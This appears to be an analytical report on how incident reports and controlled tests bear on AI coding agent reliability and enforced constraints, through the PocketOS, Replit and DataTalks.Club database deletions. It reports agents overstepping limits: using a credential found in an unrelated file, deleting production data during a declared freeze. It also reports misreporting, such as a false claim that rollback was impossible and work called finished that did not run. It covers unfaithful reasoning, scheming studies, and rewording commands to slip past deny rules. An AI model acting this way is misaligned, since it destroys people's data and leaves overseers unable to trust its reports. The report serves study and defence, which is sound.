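# Incidents and controlled tests as evidence of AI agent reliability, and when they justify enforced constraints

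## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a command shell, a file system or a cloud service. Unlike a chatbot's answer, which has no effect until a person acts on it, some of an agent's output runs as commands. A coding agent asked to fix a failing test will open files, edit them, run the tests, read the error messages and try again, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. The same access that lets it repair a program may let it delete a database. Companies and individual users have reported agents doing this, in some cases after someone had told the agent in plain language not to.

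People who build and study agents disagree about how to respond to incident reports. Some would use technical controls so that the decision no longer rests with the model. Others would first consult controlled tests that measure how often agents fail. Incident reports and controlled tests can support different conclusions, and somebody still has to decide what an agent may access or change. Most of the examples come from coding agents because they have the best public records.

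The model only produces text, some of which is a request to run a command. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result as more text. The harness also supplies the model's instructions and can refuse a request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a harness with one of the company's Claude models inside. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing "an agent" means testing the harness and the model together. A failure record therefore applies to that combination and may not carry over when the same model runs in another harness with other permissions.

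A soft instruction is a rule that the agent receives in words and that works only if the model follows it. An enforced constraint is a limit imposed from outside the model, so it does not depend on the model's compliance.

### One rule in four forms

Take the rule "do not delete production data", where production data means the live records that customers depend on, as opposed to test copies.

In its simplest form, the rule is a chat message from the user. The harness adds it to the text that the model reads, next to the task, the contents of files and the output of earlier commands. The deletion command still works, however many times the user repeats the rule. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software conference SaaStr, was building a product with the agent of Replit, an online coding service. According to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, a second-hand account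 in the Japanese trade press, he told the agent eleven times not to make changes, but it still wiped the production database, destroying more than 1,200 records.

The user can instead write the rule into a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which holds a project's standing instructions. Coding tools load these files automatically at the start of a session (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026, *Do They Do as They Are Told?*), so nobody has to repeat the rule. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, cites a count of more than 60,000 public code repositories with such files. But a context file is still a soft instruction. Anthropic describes its own version as "context, not enforced configuration". Sharma calls such files "passive text" and names two ways they lose influence. A long session dilutes the instruction among everything else the model has read, and the surrounding code may contradict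 it.

With an approval step, by contrast, the harness stops before a risky command runs, shows the command to a person and waits for a yes or a no. In Claude Code, the user sets this up with rules that allow a command, ask about it or deny it. The harness checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, so a narrow allow rule cannot override a broad deny rule. Anthropic states that these rules "are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", which makes the approval step an enforced constraint. The model cannot bypass the prompt, but the person can approve the command and often does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence that people approve dangerous ones. A more telling study gave 1,053 paid testers one prompt each, whose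 text showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The other 910 cases are misses, in which the constraint let through an action it was meant to stop. The opposite error, stopping an acceptable action, is a false block. Anthropic published the study to argue for replacing human approval with an automated classifier, and the testers were not working on their own projects. An engineer guarding a real database might do better, but would have to be far more careful than the testers for the refusal rate to be reassuring.

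A flat denial does not depend on a human paying attention, but it matches the text of a command, so it can miss a different wording with the same effect. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a rule against "git push", the command that sends code to a shared server, does not catch the equivalent "git -C . push". A deletion inside a script could evade a rule against deletions in much the same way.

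The last form puts the rule in the database. A database server keeps accounts, and its administrator decides what each account may do. If the agent's credential belongs to an account that can read and add records but not remove them, the server rejects any deletion command, however it is worded and whether the model forgot the rule, misread it or obeyed a malicious instruction planted in a file. The administrator has to choose carefully which rights to withhold, since an account that can update records can also overwrite them with blanks. The limit also covers only that one credential, so it protects little if the agent can find another for an unrestricted account. @IT, summarising an analysis by the software company Docker, notes that agents inherit cloud credentials and database connections from the people who run them, and that they read the configuration files where such secrets are often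 stored.

### Incidents, evaluations and rates

In this report, an incident is a failure that someone observes in actual use or in an unplanned setting, and that no test was designed to measure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts a narrower definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which requires harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. Under that definition, an event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. The wider sense is more useful for judging reliability, because whether an agent's mistaken deletion of data does lasting harm may depend only on whether there is a good backup.

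An agent can cause an incident without violating an instruction. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and came back from lunch to find that it had deleted the notes and his current syllabus. He later recovered the files from Dropbox. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* mentions no instruction that the agent broke. The agent plainly failed, but the case cannot serve as evidence that agents disregard instructions, because that would require an instruction covering the deletion.

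In a controlled evaluation, the tester chooses the tasks, conditions and scoring, and repeats the test a known number of times. To test the rule about production data, a tester might build a dummy database, set a task in which deletion is a tempting shortcut, run the agent 200 times and check after each run whether the tables still exist, rather than rely on the agent's report of what it did. Repetition is necessary because the same agent behaves differently from run to run. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³), so a single clean run is weak evidence.

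Exposure is the number of sessions, runs or actions in which the failure could have occurred. It is the denominator of the violation rate:

violation rate = violations of the instruction ÷ exposure

Ten deletions in 1,000 sessions is a rate of one in a hundred, but the same ten in ten million sessions is one in a million. The unit must also be stated, because a session may contain hundreds of commands, and the same agent's rate per command can be hundreds of times lower than its rate per session. Exposure includes only occasions on which something could have gone wrong, so sessions in which the agent had no route to production data do not belong in the denominator. Including them makes the agent look safer than it is. Older safety-critical fields state their goals as rates of this kind. Aviation aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to *New Paper*, in which Rabanser,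 Kapoor and Narayanan introduce a study of agent reliability.

### Possibility, frequency and preventability

With these terms, we can distinguish three questions that reports of agent failures tend to treat as one: whether a failure can happen, how often it happens, and whether a particular constraint would have prevented it.

One verified incident can settle the claim that a failure is possible. Doctors usually treat a single report of a drug's side effect as poor evidence that needs formal study, but Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that some cases are convincing by themselves. The equivalent for an agent would be a log showing that the model's instructions prohibited deleting a table, that the agent issued the deletion command anyway, and that the table was deleted. Clean runs elsewhere, however many, would not overturn that result. But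 it would establish only that this model, in this harness and with these permissions, could break this rule.

An incident must be verified before it can show that a failure is possible. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. In Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, TV4's programme director also points to human factors and a failed backup, but does not rule out AI. Until someone produces the logs, the episode does not establish even that this failure can happen.

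We can't work out how often agents fail from incident reports alone, however many there are, because we also need to know their exposure, meaning the number of relevant sessions they run. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent deletes production data in one session out of 100,000, and that its users run a million relevant sessions a day. They would suffer ten deletions a day, enough for constant coverage in the trade press, but a single developer running ten sessions a day would wait about 27 years, on average, for the first. A growing number of reports may mean that agents are getting worse or that more people are using them.

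To call the incident preventable is to claim that the data would have survived if the constraint had been in place. Because it was not in place, supporting the claim requires a causal account or an experiment. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into system factors (the agent's training and design), contextual factors (such as an ambiguous task or more tool access than the task needs), and cognitive errors (such as overlooking or misunderstanding an input). Different causes call for different remedies. Clear labels might have been enough if the agent mistook the live database for a test copy, but they would have made no difference if it knew the database was live and judged deletion the quickest repair. A credential without deletion rights would have stopped the command in either case.

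To tell such cases apart, investigators need the prompts, the tool calls and their results, the model's written reasoning, the exact versions of the model and harness, and a record of how the agent got its access. The public AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor draw on news articles, and Ezell and colleagues found that their entries lack these items. Ezell and colleagues cite an example from Paeth and colleagues (2025), who criticise existing schemes for classifying AI incidents. In the example, the same self-driving vehicle has two accidents with similar harm, one after unexpected braking and the other after misreading a stop sign. A scheme that records too little context may put both in one category, even though a fix for the first would not have prevented the second.

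Even a good causal account of an incident does not establish that a constraint would have prevented it, because an agent that meets an error message may look for another way to do the same thing. Experiments can test the constraint's effect. One kind replays the incident by running the agent again in a reconstruction of the original situation, with the constraint in place. Another compares agents with and without the constraint on the same tasks. Sharma made such a comparison using software that turns context-file rules into automatic checks. Over 300 coding tasks, compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% with written instructions alone. This kind of comparison is evidence of what the checks achieve on those tasks, but it does not show that they would have prevented any particular loss.

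### What the two sides dispute

One side holds that repeated violations show that instructions cannot be relied on for safety. "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," wrote Jer Crane, whose rental-software company PocketOS lost its production database to a coding agent, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*. Anthropic, which develops agents, takes the same position in *Steering Claude Code* (2026). It says "an instruction is the wrong tool" for things that must never happen, because Claude follows such a rule most of the time but can fail in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains a hostile instruction. On this view, a rule that must never fail should not depend on something known to fail sometimes, whatever the failure rate.

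Its supporters can also point out that regulators of medicines have long acted on incidents. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, a review covering 1953 to 2013, found that case reports were part of the evidence for 71% of the withdrawals. The share fell to 35% for the period since 2000, though the number of products was small. So the precedent is real, but regulators may be moving away from the practice.

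Those on the other side reply that the reported failures are selected anecdotes, since sessions in which nothing goes wrong don't get written up. They also attribute many of the failures less to models disobeying instructions than to people giving them too much access. @IT describes a case at Amazon Web Services in which an engineer wanted a minor bug fixed and the company's Kiro agent, which had operator-level permissions, decided to delete the production environment and rebuild it. A cost-reporting service in one of the Chinese regions was down for 13 hours. A junior employee with the same permissions could have done the same damage. They conclude that policy should rest on measured rates, since every constraint takes time and blocks some legitimate work.

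Part of the case for measurement comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who acknowledge the "horror stories" but observe that the industry lacks good tools for measuring reliability, and even a good definition of it. In their tests of 14 models, the recent ones were noticeably better at avoiding constraint violations, an improvement that a collection of old incidents would not show. They still want organisations that deploy agents to build a culture of reporting incidents. Averages can also hide differences between instructions. Voria and colleagues found that agents follow context files more often than not, but that the instructions divide sharply into those that agents follow consistently and those that they never follow.

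The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Crane's remark is about what can happen, while the demand for rates is about how often it does. Those who blame careless permissions are saying the loss was preventable, and this concedes much of the opposing case, because if a narrower credential would have saved the data, an enforced constraint would have saved it. For a rule like "do not delete production data", where the loss can be permanent and a restricted account often takes little effort to set up, the two sides disagree less in practice than their rhetoric suggests.

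It is much wider for rules that no credential can express. The context file of Microsoft's code editor VS Code forbids one component to use another's storage keys just to change that other component. Whether an edit breaks this rule depends on its purpose, so Sharma's system asks a second language model to judge. Because that model may be wrong, the system warns instead of blocking the edit. A team has good reason to ask how often its agents break the rule before it adopts stricter review of every such edit.

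## Finding out what an incident shows

Ezell and colleagues list the records an investigator needs. The steps below are for deciding what those records prove, and are written for an investigator inside the organisation that suffered the failure. An outsider with only press reports can follow them too, and will at least learn which steps require inside access.

1. Secure the logs. Save the whole session, including the prompts, tool calls, results and any reasoning that the model wrote, before anyone continues the conversation. Save the records of outside services that the agent called as well.
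2. Find the exact instruction. Copy its wording from the chat, the context file or the system prompt (the standing instructions that come with the harness), and not from a later summary.
3. Check that the instruction was in the model's context and that it covered the act. An agent can't disobey a file that the harness never loaded.
4. List the access that the agent held, including any credential it could find, whether or not anyone meant it to use that credential.
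5. Identify each barrier that was absent or failed. A safeguard that nobody switched on needs a different repair from one that was on and let the command through.
6. Note who supplied the account, what they stand to gain from it, and which parts somebody else can confirm. Ten articles that retell one post are one source.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, ran the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, and kept his data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Crane describes what happened in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that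 a program sends to a service to prove it has permission, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used that token to send Railway a single command to delete a volume, a block of storage that held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the latest backup Crane could recover at the time was three months old.

Crane published the deletion command, with the token removed, and the agent's answer when he asked it to explain itself. His post does not include the original prompt, the earlier tool calls or any reasoning the model wrote before it acted. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the request and writes that the API executed it just as it would have executed one from an automated script. Railway can therefore confirm that the request carried a valid token and targeted a production volume, but it is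 much less able to say why the agent sent the command or what its user had told it.

The missing prompt matters because accounts of the task disagree. Crane mentions only a "routine task" in staging. According to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the agent was optimising infrastructure, had been given an API key, and misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources". None of this is in Crane's post. If it were true, the user would have asked for deletions and the agent would have chosen the wrong target, whereas in Crane's version nobody asked for a deletion. His version deserves more weight because he was there, but the prompt would settle the matter. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* also says that the agent misinterpreted its task, but it is an AI-generated summary of news coverage and adds no evidence.

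Accounts also differ on the date. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives 24 April, which fits Crane's "yesterday afternoon" in a post of 25 April. Leib's (2026) ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, calls Sunday 26 April the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday. A one-day error doesn't affect the cause, but it would confuse anyone trying to match the agent's session against Railway's server records.

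Much of the coverage presents the case as an agent breaking its safety rules. In its reply to Crane, the agent quoted a rule that begins "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" and makes an exception for commands the user explicitly requests. Git records the history of a project's code. The rule's examples are a force push, which can overwrite the shared copy of that history, and a hard reset, which can discard unsaved work. Crane says the quoted rules are consistent with Cursor's documented system prompt and with his own project rules. The model therefore probably did receive them, although only the session log could confirm it.

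Read literally, the git rule did not cover the deletion, because the agent sent a web request to Railway and did not use git. Software that enforced the literal rule, by blocking force pushes and hard resets, would have let the request through. Applying the rule to the deletion means extending it by analogy, as the agent did when it called the deletion "far worse than a force push". One can argue that the rule's purpose is obvious, and that a human colleague who had read it would hesitate before deleting a database. Later in his post, Crane refers to Cursor's "don't run destructive operations" rule, which would cover the deletion but is much broader than the wording the agent quoted.

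The agent also opened its reply with "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", apparently another of its rules. This rule fits the act better, since the agent went on to say it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. But agents and people constantly act on unverified assumptions, so a breach of such a broad rule is poor evidence about how agents treat a specific prohibition. The record supports the claim that the agent took a destructive step nobody had requested, but doesn't establish that it broke an explicit rule against deleting data.

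Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains for his services, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The token was in a file that the agent could read, although nobody had given it to the agent for this task. An inventory of an agent's access therefore has to cover the whole machine.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything, and that customers cannot restrict one by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and that a project token could be limited to one environment. Crane's token had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

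Both may be partly right. A token restricted to staging would have kept the agent out of production. But a token for managing the live service's domains would presumably have needed production access, and Abdelwahab mentions no project token that can change domains but not delete volumes. He describes granular permissions for third-party apps that log in on a user's behalf, but that differs from a token stored on disk. So the available restrictions might have saved the database, depending on what Crane needed the token for.

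Several things could have stopped the command or limited the damage, starting with the harness, Cursor. Crane cites Cursor's documentation, which advertises "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop tool calls from damaging production environments, and says they failed. He does not say in his post whether that feature was on, whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the command, or whether he had allowed such commands in advance. An investigator could find this out from Cursor's settings and logs.

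Railway should have provided the next barrier. Its dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the older API route the agent used deleted the volume immediately, without confirmation. Railway has since added the same delay to that route.

The first reports were most wrong about the backups. Crane, quoting Railway's documentation, wrote that the backups were stored in the volume and disappeared with it. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made them look unavailable in the interface, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Leib reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the data was restored about 30 minutes after they made contact. Techzine still states that months of data could not be fully recovered, which was Crane's situation when he first posted. The data survived because one safeguard worked, but the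 incident still did real harm to PocketOS. Over a weekend, rental customers arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of them, while Crane rebuilt bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane was an angry customer who had already contacted lawyers, and Railway was defending its product while promoting its new safeguards. Each has reason to blame the other, so the admissions that go against their own interests are especially useful. Abdelwahab admits the missing delay and the confusing token flow. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes Crane admitting the mistake of "having a production key on our computer". The coverage has no statement from Cursor's maker, the company best placed to explain what the harness did. Leib asked both Cursor and Anthropic for comment and reports no answer from either.

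The number of articles about the case adds little evidence. *Incident 1469*, its entry in the public AI Incident Database, rests on three press reports, and the PC Gamer one draws mainly on Crane's post. Some retellings add errors. Leib, for example, wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's own code editor. An investigator does better to read Crane's and Railway's accounts directly.

### Replit and DataTalks.Club

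The instruction was much clearer in the Replit case of July 2025. The agent deleted Lemkin's database during a code freeze he had declared, a period in which nobody is to change the software. Hackaday (2025) reproduces the agent's account of the rules in replit.md, the project's context file, which included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" and a demand to show every proposed change before making it. Despite these rules, the agent ran a database push, a command that alters a database to match the program's code. A ban on all changes without permission directly covers a change to the database, whatever tool the agent uses to make it.

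The deletion itself also has better support than most such claims. Fortune (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad: "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database". Masad was speaking for the company that made the harness and ran the service, so he had a strong commercial reason to deny the deletion if he could. He also acknowledged "the 'code freeze' pain", which confirms that users had trouble enforcing a freeze, but not that Lemkin's exact wording was in the model's context when the command ran. The public evidence for that is Lemkin's screenshots, which SFist (2025) describes and which mostly show the agent's statements after the deletion. NDTV reports that Masad also promised a postmortem to find out exactly what had happened, so Replit did not yet claim to know the full cause.

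Two barriers were missing. The agent could reach the live database during development work, and Tom's Hardware reports that Replit began automatically separating development from the live database only after the incident. The freeze was also only an instruction that nothing enforced. Replit was still building a mode in which a user could plan with the agent without letting it change the code.

The agent that deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a site that offers free data courses, probably did not disobey anyone. The site's founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026). He was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a file recording which ones exist. That file was on his old computer. Without it, Terraform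 created duplicates, and Grigorev asked the agent to remove them. He then supplied the old file, which also listed the live course site. The agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff later restored the data.

Grigorev had asked for a deletion, and the agent deleted far too much. He blames himself for relying on it too heavily and does not describe a prohibition that it ignored, so the case, like the loss of Baude's syllabus, is evidence of a mistake and not of disobedience. Press summaries can blur this distinction. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, an article about PocketOS, has one sentence on what is probably the same event, saying that Claude "was blamed" for deleting a developer's production setup and 2.5 years of records. The sentence leaves out the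 developer's name and the instruction, and it comes just after a passage about an agent violating its safety rules, so a reader could easily take it for another case of disobedience.

### Why a confession is weak evidence

Crane treats the agent's reply, which reads like a confession, as proof of what went wrong, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing." When a user asks an agent why it did something, the model writes an answer from the text in its context, which includes the task, the commands, their results and the user's question. That text contains no record of the computation that produced the command. The model may give the true cause, or it may give the explanation that best fits a conversation in which a user demands to know why something terrible happened.

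The way people ask an agent to explain an incident can shape its answer. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, notes that Lemkin even asked Replit's agent for a grovelling apology letter. An agent under that kind of pressure is likely to apologize whatever caused the incident. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company’s Entire Database*, similarly warns that Crane's account of the PocketOS incident is "not wholly reliable" because it relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis.

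Replit's agent falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. According to a summary of Ars Technica's *Two major AI coding tools wiped out user data*, Lemkin later found that the rollback worked. Hackaday nevertheless reported that Replit had no rollback feature and that everything was lost. The Stack faults Lemkin for believing the agent. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent also said it had "panicked instead of thinking". If the agent was wrong about something that could be checked, there is little reason to trust its account of its own state of mind, which nobody can check.

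Experimental evidence also shows that a model's explanation of what it did can be wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal steps by which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. The model got the sum right, but when the researchers asked how, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which did not match the steps they had traced. Adding two numbers is very different from running a cloud server, but this is one of the few cases in which researchers could compare a model's explanation with what had happened inside it.

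Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, because no accusation has influenced it yet, but it too can omit the real cause. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old, and neither was running tools, so these percentages do not transfer to a coding agent of 2026. They do show that a log can contain pages of sensible reasoning and still omit the factor that changed the model's decision.

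Some evidence, however, suggests that models may have some access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. That rate, achieved under favourable conditions, is too low for an accident report to rely on this ability.

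The confession is still useful because an investigator can check parts of it. The PocketOS agent wrote that Crane had never asked it to delete anything, and the prompt would show whether that is true. It also wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation, and the tool calls would show whether it had. The investigator can compare its quotations from the rules with the files. Its statement that it guessed the deletion would stay within staging is harder to check, because it concerns what the model assumed before it acted. Unless the model wrote the assumption down at the time, an investigator can only treat it as a hypothesis and test it in a replay, for instance by clearly labelling the volume as production and seeing whether the agent still deletes it.

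In its reply, the agent described guessing wrongly which environment the command would affect, then comparing its actions with its rules only after Crane had asked. Even taken at face value, this does not support PC Gamer's conclusion that the agent knew it was going against its guidelines and "pressed ahead anyway".

### The three cases compared

| Case | Instruction | Access | Missing barrier | Quality of evidence |
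|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The quoted rule names git commands and does not clearly cover the deletion; by Crane's account, nobody requested one | Token for the whole Railway account, found in an unrelated file | No confirmation or delay on the API route; state of Cursor's guardrails unknown | Good for the deletion, which Railway confirms; weak for the cause, without the prompt, the session log or a statement from Cursor |
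| Replit, July 2025 | Explicit freeze that covers the act | Production database, reachable during development work | No separation of development from production; no way to enforce the freeze | Good for the deletion, which Masad confirms; moderate for the breach, which rests mainly on Lemkin's screenshots |
| DataTalks.Club, 2026 | No prohibition reported; Grigorev had asked for duplicates to be removed | Terraform control over the live site | No effective check before "destroy"; snapshots deleted with the database | Moderate: a detailed account by the owner, who blames himself, without independent confirmation |

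## Turning incidents into a failure rate

The losses of Crane, Lemkin and Grigorev cannot give a failure rate without a figure for exposure. Collections of incidents also omit that figure, and because some are now large, readers can easily mistake their totals for a measure of how often agents fail.

### What collections of incidents count

Because the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on the news, they share its biases. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue in *Scheming in the wild* that news coverage favours failures that are novel or emotive, that centre on a human story, or that do measurable harm such as a death. The PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds and came with a written confession, suited the news well. News outlets will not report on an agent that ignores a rule about file names and fixes the names when its user complains, however often this happens.

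Totals also depend on what counts as one incident. The PocketOS deletion has an entry in both databases, so adding their totals counts it twice. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry, but it covers a study of nearly 700 separate cases.

The study behind that entry is *Scheming in the wild* itself, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, produced partly to avoid relying on news. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting misbehaviour or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 they collected 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post, with its screenshots, and scored the evidence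 out of 9; 895 posts scored 5 or more. After merging posts about the same event and removing laboratory experiments, the researchers had 698 incidents. Without that clean-up, the total would have been 28% higher.

The study classes all 698 incidents as "scheming-related", a category that covers agents that openly act against their users' wishes as well as agents that conceal what they are doing. Of these, 516 (74%) have the minimum score of 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. Only one scored 8, in which an agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib after he rejected its code. The scoring was fairly consistent in a test on 52 posts. Agreement was 0.70 between two human reviewers and 0.77 between the model and their consensus, where 1 is perfect agreement.

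Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, so growing discussion of misbehaving AI cannot explain the whole increase. But the rise may reflect heavier use of agents rather than a higher failure rate, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues had no count of sessions to distinguish the two. The 183,420 posts cannot serve as the denominator either. Dividing the 698 incidents by that number gives 0.38%, which is how often an alarming post led to a distinct, credible incident, not how often a session went wrong.

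The researchers compare their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report reactions to medicines. The comparison is fair because both can give early warning of a problem without showing how common it is.

Reports on social media are also a poor guide to which failures are common. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect, and sorted the 6,623 failures it found into 23 kinds. They then showed written examples to 73 experienced users and asked whether the same thing had happened to them. The ranking of failures by number of Reddit reports had almost no correlation with the ranking by share of users affected (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). Excessive flattery or apology had happened to 13 of the 16 people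 asked about it but accounted for only 89 of the Reddit failures, while exposure of private information had happened to 1 person in 14 and accounted for 163.

The survey asked only 14 to 17 people about each kind of failure, and it asked whether the failure had ever happened rather than how often, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Even so, it doesn't support treating report counts as frequencies. The participants also rated more severe failures as harder to notice. Incident reports may therefore miss some serious failures as well as trivial ones, and we cannot assume that the true rate of serious failure is lower than it appears from the headlines.

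### The objection to anecdotes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute set out the general objection to this kind of evidence in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They criticise laboratory research claiming that AI models scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals that people did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. In a famous episode, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on first seeing a swan. But her trainers had a huge amount of signing to choose from, and they never worked out how often a fitting pair of signs would turn up by chance.

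Funding for the field dried up after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. The videos showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. In one "sentence" of 16 signs, Nim was only begging for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in a well-known story about GPT-4. OpenAI's safety document for the model describes it posing as a blind person while trying to hire a TaskRabbit worker to get it past a test designed to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom add that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much encouragement the model had.

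Only part of this objection carries over to agent incidents. We can check whether a database table still exists without the kind of interpretation needed to decide whether Washoe had named the swan. The objection is much stronger against claims about how often incidents happen. Lemkin's screenshots reached the public for the same reason as Washoe's "water bird", because somebody found them remarkable. Shaffer Shane and colleagues offer real-world transcripts partly to answer critics who call laboratory experiments artificial. The transcripts are less artificial, but a user still chose to post each one.

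Terrace's remedy is more useful here. Researchers who hold the complete logs of a known set of sessions know how much the agent was used and can count failures that nobody thought worth posting. They can also read what the user typed and check whether the user led the agent into the behaviour, as Nim's trainers did. That answers much of the objection, but not all of it. Summerfield and colleagues also want control conditions, because any system with some randomness will sometimes behave imperfectly. A log shows how often an agent broke a rule, but not how often it would have done the same thing if nobody had stated the rule.

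### Failures in 20,574 logged sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come close to applying Terrace's method to coding agents. They analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Developers had saved 14,789 of these, dating from September 2024 to April 2026, with SpecStory, which stores conversations with an agent as files, and had published the files on GitHub. The other 5,785 sessions date from the first four months of 2026 and came from developers who had agreed to public logging through Entire.io. Some sessions were in a code editor, with agents such as Cursor, and others were in a terminal, with agents such as Claude Code.

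GPT-5.4, a language model, first read each session as a whole, because a complaint in one message may refer to an instruction several messages earlier. It listed every episode in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions, and it had to support each one with quotations from the log. This produced 29,896 candidates. The researchers inspected 100 by hand and found two recurring mistakes. The model flagged conduct that the developer had not minded, and it recorded failures to act when the log might have omitted the actions.

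They therefore had the model recheck the candidates and reject any that the quotations did not support. It kept 16,118, or 54%, so skipping this second check would have nearly doubled the number of reported failures. Two experts reviewed 200 of the episodes it kept, found every quotation in the original logs, and judged 93% of the episodes to be genuine. They also rated how completely the method had captured the episodes in 30 sessions, giving it an average of 1.77 out of 2.

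The most common failure was violating a constraint the developer had stated, which appeared in 38.33% of episodes. The next most common were misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) and misreporting the agent's own work, for example by calling a feature finished when it did not run (22.58%). An episode could have more than one label. Many of the violations were minor, such as continuing to ask for confirmation after the developer had said to stop, or turning a small change to one database column into a full migration. The model attributed about three-quarters of the violations to a failure to follow an instruction the agent had clearly received.

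In 90.50% of all episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse.

| Event | Count | Per 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Any episode | 16,118 | about 7,830 |
| Constraint violation | about 6,180 | about 3,000 |
| Damage that was easy to reverse | 1,361 | about 660 |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 11 | about 5.3 |

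The last column gives episodes per 10,000 sessions, not the number of sessions affected, because one session can contain several episodes. Developers complained of a broken rule about 560 times as often as they suffered lasting damage. The complaint rate is evidence of how well agents follow rules, and the damage rate is evidence of how dangerous they are.

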